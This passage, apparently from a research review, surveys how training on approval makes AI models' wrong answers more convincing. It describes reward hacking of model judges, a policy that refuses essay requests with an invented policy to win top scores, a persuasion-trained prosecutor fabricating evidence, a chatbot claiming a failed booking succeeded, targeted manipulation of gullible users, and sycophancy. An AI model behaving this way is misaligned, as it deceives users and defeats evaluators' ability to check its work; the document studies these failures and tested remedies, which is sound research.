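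Approval can therefore rise without any gain in accuracy even when both models have the full question, which weakens the suggestion that the original pattern requires a broken setup. But Wang's training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes the reward easier to exploit. The judge that accepted more answers also supplied the reward, so the experiment does not show that the errors would have convinced anyone else. The original study's main contribution was to extend the result from the reward to human evaluators.

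### What remains in each setting

The reading result with the Chatbot Arena reward is no longer good evidence that RLHF leaves accuracy flat in reading comprehension, but it still supports a narrower claim. People who had the passage in front of them accepted far more of the wrong answers after RLHF than before it, and the critique does not challenge that measurement. But the model usually couldn't work out the correct answer, and its reward couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The result therefore shows that training a model to argue about questions it can't answer, with a judge that can't check the answers, can make its arguments more convincing to people. The same conditions can arise in ordinary training when a question is too hard for both the model and its evaluators, but developers would rarely choose a set of questions in which almost nine out of ten were unanswerable.

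The result with the task-specific reward is a weaker guide to ordinary RLHF, although nobody has re-run that experiment. The reward model had to predict people's verdicts without seeing the passage, or the verified quotations those people had used, so it could learn little except which arguments sounded right. People's error rate also rose the most in this setting. Both facts fit a language model that learned to produce good arguments regardless of the truth, but without a re-run we can't tell how much the missing text contributed.

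The programming result holds up best. The limits affected about a third of the problems, and the reward did not depend on a judge with missing information. Chandna and colleagues also tested the released starting model and measured its accuracy at 35%, close to the original figure. The main weaknesses are that only ten people evaluated the programs and that the reward used just two easy tests, when a developer with 34 tests for every problem would normally use them all. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that, when a project has only a few simple tests, training on them can produce wrong programs that also get past a programmer who has ten minutes to check them.

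## Experiments in which a language model acts as the judge

Human evaluation is expensive. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of it, and a language model can judge answers far more cheaply. Wang completed 42 training runs against model judges and tracked how often each judge accepted wrong answers, and the whole project used about 67 hours of processor time. Model judges also allow cleaner comparisons, because researchers can show a model the same answer under new instructions as often as they like. If the problems have known answers, a short program can measure correctness.

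The drawback of using a language model as the judge is that the tricks that fool it may differ from those that fool people.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far a policy can push up a reward model's score before its answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of comparisons, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models to imitate its labels. They then trained a policy against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

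The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, a standard measure of drift. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and at about 2.7 times that distance the gold score is back where it started. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. A drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

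*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The effect of the amount of data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

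In this design the gold model acts as the labeller and is right by definition. The experiment measures how a policy exploits differences between a reward model and its labeller, but can't detect the labeller's mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball as an example of what they left out.

### Approval without correctness

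The judges in Wang's mathematics experiment worked without the correct answers and served as evaluators that could be wrong. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, and the policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The policy generated eight solutions to each problem, and the judge answered yes or no to whether each final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured yes, and training made the higher-scoring solutions in each group more likely.

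The table shows results for the larger policy over 150 rounds of training. Acceptance and accuracy come from the same 200 test problems. The false-positive rate comes from training problems, and its second value is an average over the last 50 rounds.

| Source of the reward | Judge's acceptance | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5B | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% | 56% to 98% |
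| Llama 3.2 judge, 3B | 65% to 93% | 61% to 44% | 54% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3B | 69% to 90% | 61% to 59% | 36% to 78% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% | 22% to 54% |
| Correct answers | – | 61% to 65% | – |

With the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, the policy got worse at mathematics while the judge came to accept nearly everything. With the 7B judge, the policy's accuracy didn't change, but the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted more than doubled. The program that checked answers slightly inflated this increase because it sometimes picked out the wrong number, such as the 2 in "240 oysters in 2 hours". Of 50 accepted solutions from this pairing that the program had marked wrong, 12 were right. Correcting for this shrinks the effect by only about a tenth.

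With the 3B judge, the share of correct training solutions rose from 51% to a peak of 74%. Wang found that most of this rise came from more consistent sampling. Early in training, the policy often sampled a wrong solution to a problem it would have solved by always choosing its most likely next word. Training made the sampled solutions more like the ones produced by that method, whose accuracy hardly changed. This helps a user who receives a random sample, but the policy hadn't learned to solve many new problems. Rewarding correct answers had the same early effect, so the effect isn't a sign that the policy was exploiting the judge.

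Wang takes a phrase from the title of Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). Zhou had a single model write answers and judge them, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, two rounds of training raised the acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance stayed level and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

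Accuracy was so low because Zhou had restricted the model's reasoning so that there would be many errors for the judge to accept. Since a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, the verification gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason normally, it got 84% right and the gap reached only about 9 points. Even then, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-training.

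The pattern also appeared on harder tasks without the restriction. A small Qwen3 model, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, and Zhou picked one that the same model accepted as judge. Compared with picking a program at random, this raised the verification gap from 20 to 59 points and the share of selected programs that passed their tests from 27% to 29%.

### What the accepted errors look like

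In one problem from Wang's experiment, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, when the sum is 41. The 7B judge gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

The solution is tidy except for one slip at the end, and it contains no strange text aimed at confusing a language model. A person who redid the sum would catch the mistake, but someone who skimmed the solution might not. However, Wang did not show the solutions to people who did not know the answers. When an AI model sorted 220 accepted solutions by their first error, 127 had set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip, 28 had misread the question, and a few were correct.

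The policies were already making mistakes of this sort before reinforcement learning. One problem asked about the populations of three cities, and the right answer was 12,000. The smaller policy's first two attempts gave 7,000 and 14,500. The 3B judge scored them 0.15 and 0.32, and accepted the second. After 22 rounds of training, the policy answered 1,550 in a short, confident solution that claimed 3 × 2,000 − 500 = 550, and the judge gave it 0.68. This is what one would expect if training amplified errors that the judge was already prone to accept, though a single problem can't establish a trend.

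### Why better judges also fail

Wang asked what determines how much a policy can fool its judge. Wang measured this as the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. With the 7B judge and the larger policy, for example, the rate rose from 22% to 54%, which is 32 of a possible 78 points, or 41%. Wang measured the judge's quality before training using AUROC, which shows how well the judge's scores separated correct solutions from wrong ones.

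Across 12 pairings of a policy with a judge, better judges tended to be fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, larger judges were fooled less deeply. For the smaller policy, the depth was 98% with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, 82% with the 3B and 37% with the 7B. Size mattered less across families, since the depth was 67% for an 8B Llama judge and 85% for a 7B OLMo-2 judge.

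An alternative explanation is the judge's advantage over the policy. Kenton and colleagues, in a 2026 study of debate training, reported that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang therefore compared the 0.5B policy and 3B judge with the 1.5B policy and 7B judge. The 3B judge had the larger advantage over its policy, in both size and measured skill, yet the policy fooled it to a depth of 50% about 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison also counted against this explanation.

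Twelve pairings are too few to settle the matter. They reuse the same judges and only two policies, so they are not independent, and each is based on two to four training runs. Wang could not statistically separate the judge's own quality from its advantage over the policy. The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy, as a person is when checking work they couldn't do themselves, because the only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems almost as well.

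Zhou's results suggest that a judge can accept wrong answers even to problems it can solve. The 4B judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, yet after self-training it accepted 91% of the wrong answers. Telling it to recompute each answer before deciding lowered this rate only to 72%. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the proposed solution throughout.

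Having the judge reach its own answer independently should limit false positives, because it would then accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore couldn't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. A false-positive rate of 72% means that the judge was relying on the solution it was supposed to check.

Zhou also used a strict version of this method as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed solution, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped errors from becoming more convincing, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat. The method also requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that is easy to compare. In the coding task, answering first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were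 wrong.

### Tricks that work on other judges

Zhou had other models judge the 4B model's wrong answers from before and after self-training. They accepted more of the later ones, so a developer could not rely on a second model to catch the errors. The false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for an 8B Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a 12B Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a 14B Qwen3 judge. When the original judge, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, the rate still rose from 44% to 65% on average. When Zhou used their unanimous approval as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three, and a judge that had played no part in training also accepted more errors.

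Wang found less transfer than Zhou. Solutions that had fooled the 1.5B judge did little or nothing to fool a 3B Llama judge, and those that had fooled the larger Qwen2.5 judges only partly fooled it, to a depth of between 7% and 36%. The two studies are closer than they appear, because the rise Zhou measured for Llama is about 17% on the same scale. How much errors transfer seems to depend on which judges are involved, and chance also matters. When Zhou repeated the self-training with a Gemma model, errors became more convincing in three of five runs.

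Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the clearest case of a trick that works on models but would probably fail with people. They applied Gao and colleagues' design to open-ended requests, such as writing an essay, and used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, while others gave one straight away. Their scores were the reward for training policies such as the 8B version of Llama 3.1.

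When policies trained against judges that didn't reason, the gold judge's scores showed the familiar rise and fall. These policies ended up with nearly perfect scores from their own judge and poor ones from the gold judge, and larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained against 4B and 8B reasoning judges reached high scores from the gold judge too. The standard test of how often a judge agrees with the gold judge would not have predicted this difference, since a 14B judge that didn't reason agreed slightly more often than the 4B reasoning judge did.

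When the researchers read the Llama policy's answers, they found that the improvement was not real, because the policy had learned to refuse requests. When asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and quoted an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The gold judge judged the refusal correct and gave it a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy consistently. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this strategy did not help.

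The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which another model, GPT-4.1, compares pairs of answers. In creative writing, the policy beat the benchmark's baseline answers about 90% of the time, ranking above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, two much stronger models. Liu and colleagues did not show the answers to people, but a person who had asked for an essay would notice that the answer did not contain one.

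Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold judge only if the reasoning judges had first learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Without that step, the policies did not fool the gold judge, and its scores fell as usual. The reasoning judges probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that exploited them could exploit the gold judge too. Wen and colleagues had proposed that a policy could learn to exploit people in the same way, by exploiting a reward model that imitates them.

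### When persuasion is the goal

In the experiments described so far, the judge was supposed to reward good answers. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion instead. Their results show which methods a model learns when it is rewarded only for changing someone's mind, but they can't show that a model trained to be correct would start to mislead.

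One experiment used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A Qwen3 model played the prosecutor and received a list of the real evidence. Over three rounds, it tried to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

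The untrained 4B prosecutor raised a sceptical juror's probability of guilt from 10% to 59%. After 100 rounds of training, it raised it from 10% to 96%. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the prosecutor had been instructed to be honest about what it presented. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained model cited a handwritten note that did not exist and a "public-house surveillance video", although the case predated surveillance video.

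A human juror would surely have questioned the video. The model juror had less reason to, because it had been told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that anything the prosecutor revealed was true. The experiment therefore rewarded fabrication more reliably than a suspicious listener would. Even so, the trained models also made up more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice.

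Across 8,800 conversations, Wei and colleagues found that giving false information, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a large change in belief, after allowing for differences between cases and instructions. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes, so honest methods could have earned reward too. But a reward based only on the juror's belief gives the model no incentive to choose logical argument over the other tactics.

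#### Lying or failing to notice

To test whether a prosecutor model recognises that its invented evidence is false, the researchers collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, and asked the models at each stage whether the claims were true. They asked once in a plain question about the case and once in the middle of the trial, when a judge interrupted and required a truthful answer.

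The models recognised some of their fabrications but accepted others as real evidence, so Wei and colleagues conclude that both explanations are partly correct. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false than earlier ones, but the models became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on. They also made more mistakes during a trial than when asked directly.

The plain question gives better evidence than a trial that a model failed to notice a claim was false. A model that vouches for a false claim during a trial may be continuing to deceive, because training rewarded it for defending its case, so the test can't distinguish a sincere mistake from an insincere answer.

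The researchers added training in spotting fabrications, and the models became almost perfect at it but used misleading tactics about as often as before. This suggests that failing to notice fabrications was not the main cause of the tactics. When the researchers penalised the tactics instead, the models used them less but did not become much better at spotting fabrications.

#### Reducing the misleading tactics

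Listing forbidden tactics in the prompt, or first training the model on honest examples, helped at the start, but the effect faded as the model trained for persuasion. In some cases the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that a tactic was forbidden but used it anyway.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues had a model auditor check each trial for 11 misleading or coercive tactics and subtracted 0.3 for each one it found. The juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, so three tactics cancelled out the largest possible gain. This penalty, combined with the list of forbidden tactics and honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, cut the 4B model's use of such tactics by 72%. It also made the model less persuasive, as the change in the juror's belief grew by 31%, compared with about 76% when the model was trained on belief alone. The penalty reduced coercion more than it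 reduced distortion and fabrication.

The same auditor set the penalty and measured the improvement, so the model could have learned to hide its tactics from the auditor. The researchers checked for this only on a small scale. Human annotators reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials, some from models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The annotators could see the verdicts during their review, which may have made them more likely to agree.

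## Evidence from user feedback and released chatbots

Paid annotators usually work from instructions, which often ask them to judge whether an answer is correct, but users who click thumbs up under a chatbot's reply have no instructions. The click may mean that the answer was right, friendly, or what the user hoped to hear. Users sometimes know more than annotators, because someone who runs a suggested program finds out whether it works. But users can rate a reply before any mistake in it has caused trouble, so their ratings tend to be a poorer guide to correctness than annotators' ratings.

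*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for developers to use these ratings anyway: they are free, they suit a company that wants satisfied customers, and they could help a model adapt to each person. This adaptation is also a danger, because a chatbot often has notes on its user from earlier conversations and could learn which tricks work on which users. A model trained on annotators' ratings usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

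### Simulated users and a failed booking

Williams and colleagues studied this danger with simulated users. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had Llama 3 or GPT-4o-mini play the users and rate the model's replies. Each simulated user wanted support for a harmful habit, was unsure whether to try something risky, asked about politics, or wanted help with a booking.

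A thumbs up applies to a single reply, so it doesn't provide the paired comparisons that a standard reward model needs. The researchers instead used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies marked good or bad. In each round, the chatbot held a fresh batch of conversations, the simulated users scored them, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sixteenths. KTO then made replies like those in the high-scoring conversations more likely and replies like those in the low-scoring ones less likely, and the next round used the updated chatbot. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

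In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed. The chatbot received an error message that the user could not see, and simulated users tended to give low ratings to replies that mentioned an error. In one conversation, a user wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The reservation system was down, and its error message included an instruction not to give false information. The trained chatbot replied that it had "successfully booked a table". In other conversations, it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or tried to talk the user out of the plan.

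The false booking is a simple case of a problem Lang and colleagues describe in theory, in which hiding a failure earns more reward because the evaluator sees only part of what happened. It is also the closest of the four settings to a convincing wrong answer. In the conversations about politics and harmful habits, the chatbot mainly learned to endorse what the user already thought or wanted.

#### Targeting a few users

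Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which only 2% of the simulated users did. The rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful habit in the 2% and still gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by a profile in its memory, which listed traits such as "gullible" or "independent".

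The researchers illustrated this with two nearly identical users, both named Mateo, who had shouted at their kitchen staff and snapped at their wives. The chatbot told the independent Mateo that admitting the harm took courage and offered to help him find the cause. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and to blame for his stress.

The exponential formula for the optimal policy may explain why a small minority of gullible users is enough. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and a user's profile is part of the prompt, so training can change the replies to gullible users without changing anyone else's. An average over all users would barely change. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same as before training.

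The profiles made these users unusually easy to identify. In follow-up experiments, half the users rewarded harmful replies, and subtler clues, such as small differences in the first message, distinguished them from the others. The chatbot still learned to treat the two groups differently, though in some settings it was slightly worse at telling them apart.

#### Attempts to prevent it

Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the chatbot from learning to encourage harmful habits, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve its scores on the standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

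The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it led to a different problem. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After ordinary training on user feedback, the chatbot made up details of a $50 pass. After training with the filter, it instead agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A reviewer would find little to object to in any sentence of that reply, but the chatbot didn't mention that its request had failed.

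#### What the simulation leaves open

The experiment shows that a simple training method can quickly produce false confirmations if users reward them, even when the starting model almost never gives them. But the users were simulated, and the researchers' instructions shaped their ratings. The experiment therefore cannot show how many real people would reward a false confirmation, or how they would rate the chatbot after arriving at the restaurant and finding they had no table.

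Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback of this kind. They cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence that real people are susceptible, but Chandna and colleagues have since weakened the half of that evidence that came from the reading task. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That fits their results but doesn't establish that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

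### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

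In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and data freshness. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

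Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model would do well in the trial too.

Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a release even when its metrics are good.

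The new reward may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted the model's standing instructions from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI's emergency fix shows that the instructions affected the behaviour, but not that they caused the problem.

The episode is better evidence of a chatbot agreeing with users than of one making wrong answers convincing. Praising a user's bad plan reinforces a mistake the user has already made, while inventing support for a wrong answer introduces a new one. Thumbs-up clicks could reward both behaviors, but OpenAI's two accounts include no figures for the model's accuracy or for how often users believed something false.

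### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks language models by users' votes, some of which Wen and colleagues used to train one of their reward models. It started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Visitors vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site doesn't check the answers for accuracy, so a vote for a well-written wrong answer counts as much as any other.

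#### Correcting for style

The people who run the ranking have tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from the usual way of calculating scores, which uses the same curve as a reward model, and adds terms for style:

P(model A beats model B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄))

Here s is a model's score, and each z measures how much more of one of four style features (length, headers, bold text and lists) A's answer has than B's. Each difference is relative to the two answers' total, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short. Fitting the formula to past votes gives each model a score with the estimated effect of style removed.

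Length mattered most, with a weight about eight times that of any other feature. Correcting for all four changed the ranking considerably.

| Model | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

Arena later added emoji use and tone to the analysis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did better than expected, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

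These corrections come from observed votes, so they can't fully separate style from quality. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and the correction would remove credit the model deserved. Even when two answers have the same length, layout and tone, the corrected score can still reward one for an error that voters find convincing, such as an invented quotation.

#### The dispute over tuned entries

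In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the LMArena leaderboard, where it ranked second. Users noticed that the public version lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental model's rank fell once LMArena corrected for tone and emoji.

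In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. They counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on the site before releasing Llama 4, and objected that a company could test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It estimated that testing 50 versions would inflate the best one's score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes. Arena said this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

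New votes remove only the part of a lead that is due to luck, so a version that really appeals to voters more than the others keeps its lead. Arena attributes any larger gain to "substantial model improvements", but the votes alone are not enough to tell whether the winning version is more accurate or just more appealing. Testing many versions and releasing the favourite therefore optimises for approval, even if no vote is used in training.

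Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from the site raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that a language model judges that benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

#### The leaderboard in 2026

Under a stricter policy dated 30 April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tests is the one it intends to release, and Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version differs (Arena, 2026). This makes the leaderboard a more accurate guide to the models the public gets, but a developer can still tune the released model to please voters.

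Arena (2026) reports that its site has more than 10 million monthly users and has collected 82 million votes. It also sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgements. In June, Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that this service had annualised revenue of $100 million. Developers can therefore buy information about what people approve of.

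Scores at the top are close. In the ranking for 16–22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503. That difference implies Gemini would win only about 53% of votes between the two. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, cautions that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not a test of ability.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

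*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in opinion directly, which clicks and votes don't. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, language models tried to persuade people to adopt a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A language model with web search also rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the chatbots made. On a subset, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

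The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This was a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning because it left the chatbot's parameters unchanged. In a separate test, they fine-tuned chatbots to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They also told one chatbot to use fabricated information.

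| Change to the chatbot | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The first two rows are for open versions of Llama with little other training. Without the reward model, conversations with them moved opinions by 7.3 points. The reward model had a smaller effect on commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their draft replies were more alike, which gave it less to choose from.

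False claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive chatbots made more factual claims of every kind, and that once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasiveness. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, that a chatbot making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

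In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, invented evidence seemed to help wrong answers win approval. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot arguing for a political position can usually find true facts that support it, whereas a model defending a wrong answer about a story may have no good evidence. Voters on Arena also favour longer answers, so training on approval might encourage the same large number of claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. They rewarded changes in opinion, and had already instructed their chatbots to persuade.

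### Comparing one released model with another

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two released versions of GPT-4o, dated August 2024 and March 2025, which they believe are the same size. The newer version changed opinions by 3.5 points more, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

Outsiders cannot tell whether training on user approval is to blame, because they see only the finished model. OpenAI says that its updates often combine many small adjustments, and user approval is only one of the rewards it uses. The newer version came out a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew, which suggests a link but does not establish one. To trace a convincing error to approval, a developer would need to train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward, then have people judge both on questions with known answers. OpenAI's accounts of the April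 update describe no such comparison.

Comparisons between generations of models have the same problem. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is one such comparison. Larger and more refined models were more accurate overall, but according to a summary by OODA Loop, wrong answers made up a growing share of the responses that were not accurate. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said the newer models gave plausible but incorrect answers where they might have avoided the question. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert said that people rely too much on models and fail to recognise incorrect answers, so human supervision is not a solution.

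A model that declines fewer questions can mislead more people without becoming more persuasive. Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, declines 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one answers 60 correctly, declines 5 and gets 35 wrong. The newer model gives more right answers, but it can still mislead more users even if its wrong answers are no more convincing than the older model's. The newer models in the *Nature* study also differed from the older ones in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback.

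Those models are now out of date. The researchers later collected examples of similar problems in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this evidence was anecdotal, and both models are now old too. More recent studies have found much higher accuracy on some tasks. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), the models answered nearly all the questions correctly, but models from different companies made identical mistakes on the hardest ones, so a user who checked one chatbot's answer against another's could have missed these errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models on automating educational assessment and found that most were highly accurate when they finished the task, but several failed completely on some attempts.

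Neither result shows whether people have become better at noticing the errors that remain. Jones and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of newer models' influence on people, since its GPT-5 chatbot persuaded most of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. But that chatbot had instructions to persuade, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of training on approval.

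## Changes to training and evaluation that have been tested

Researchers have tested several ways to stop training from rewarding convincing errors. A remedy has to keep working while the policy trains against it. An experiment on a fixed set of answers can show that a judge catches more mistakes, but not whether the improvement lasts after a policy has made thousands of attempts to get past that judge. The best test is whether the false-positive rate stays down as training continues, but few experiments report it.

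| Change | Did a policy train under it? | Who judged the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written critiques | No | People |
| A critic trained with the policy | Yes | A model |
| Solutions trained to be checkable | Yes | A model in training, people afterwards |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | Yes | Models in training, people afterwards |
| Automatic checks of correctness | Yes | A program in training, people afterwards |

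### Critiques written for the judge

A more direct way to help a judge than the probe that failed for Wen and colleagues is to point out where an answer may be wrong. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes an early test in which labelers looked for flaws in answers with and without model-written critiques. With the critiques, they found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, and took about as long as they did without them. They also rated the answers lower. The lower ratings could mean fewer false positives, but they could also mean that labelers became stricter with every answer and rejected more good ones too.

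McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, recorded the bugs, and ranked several critiques of each altered program. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. A critic trained on approval could itself learn to describe convincing bugs that don't exist, but a contractor who knows where the real bug is should be harder to fool. Critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse.

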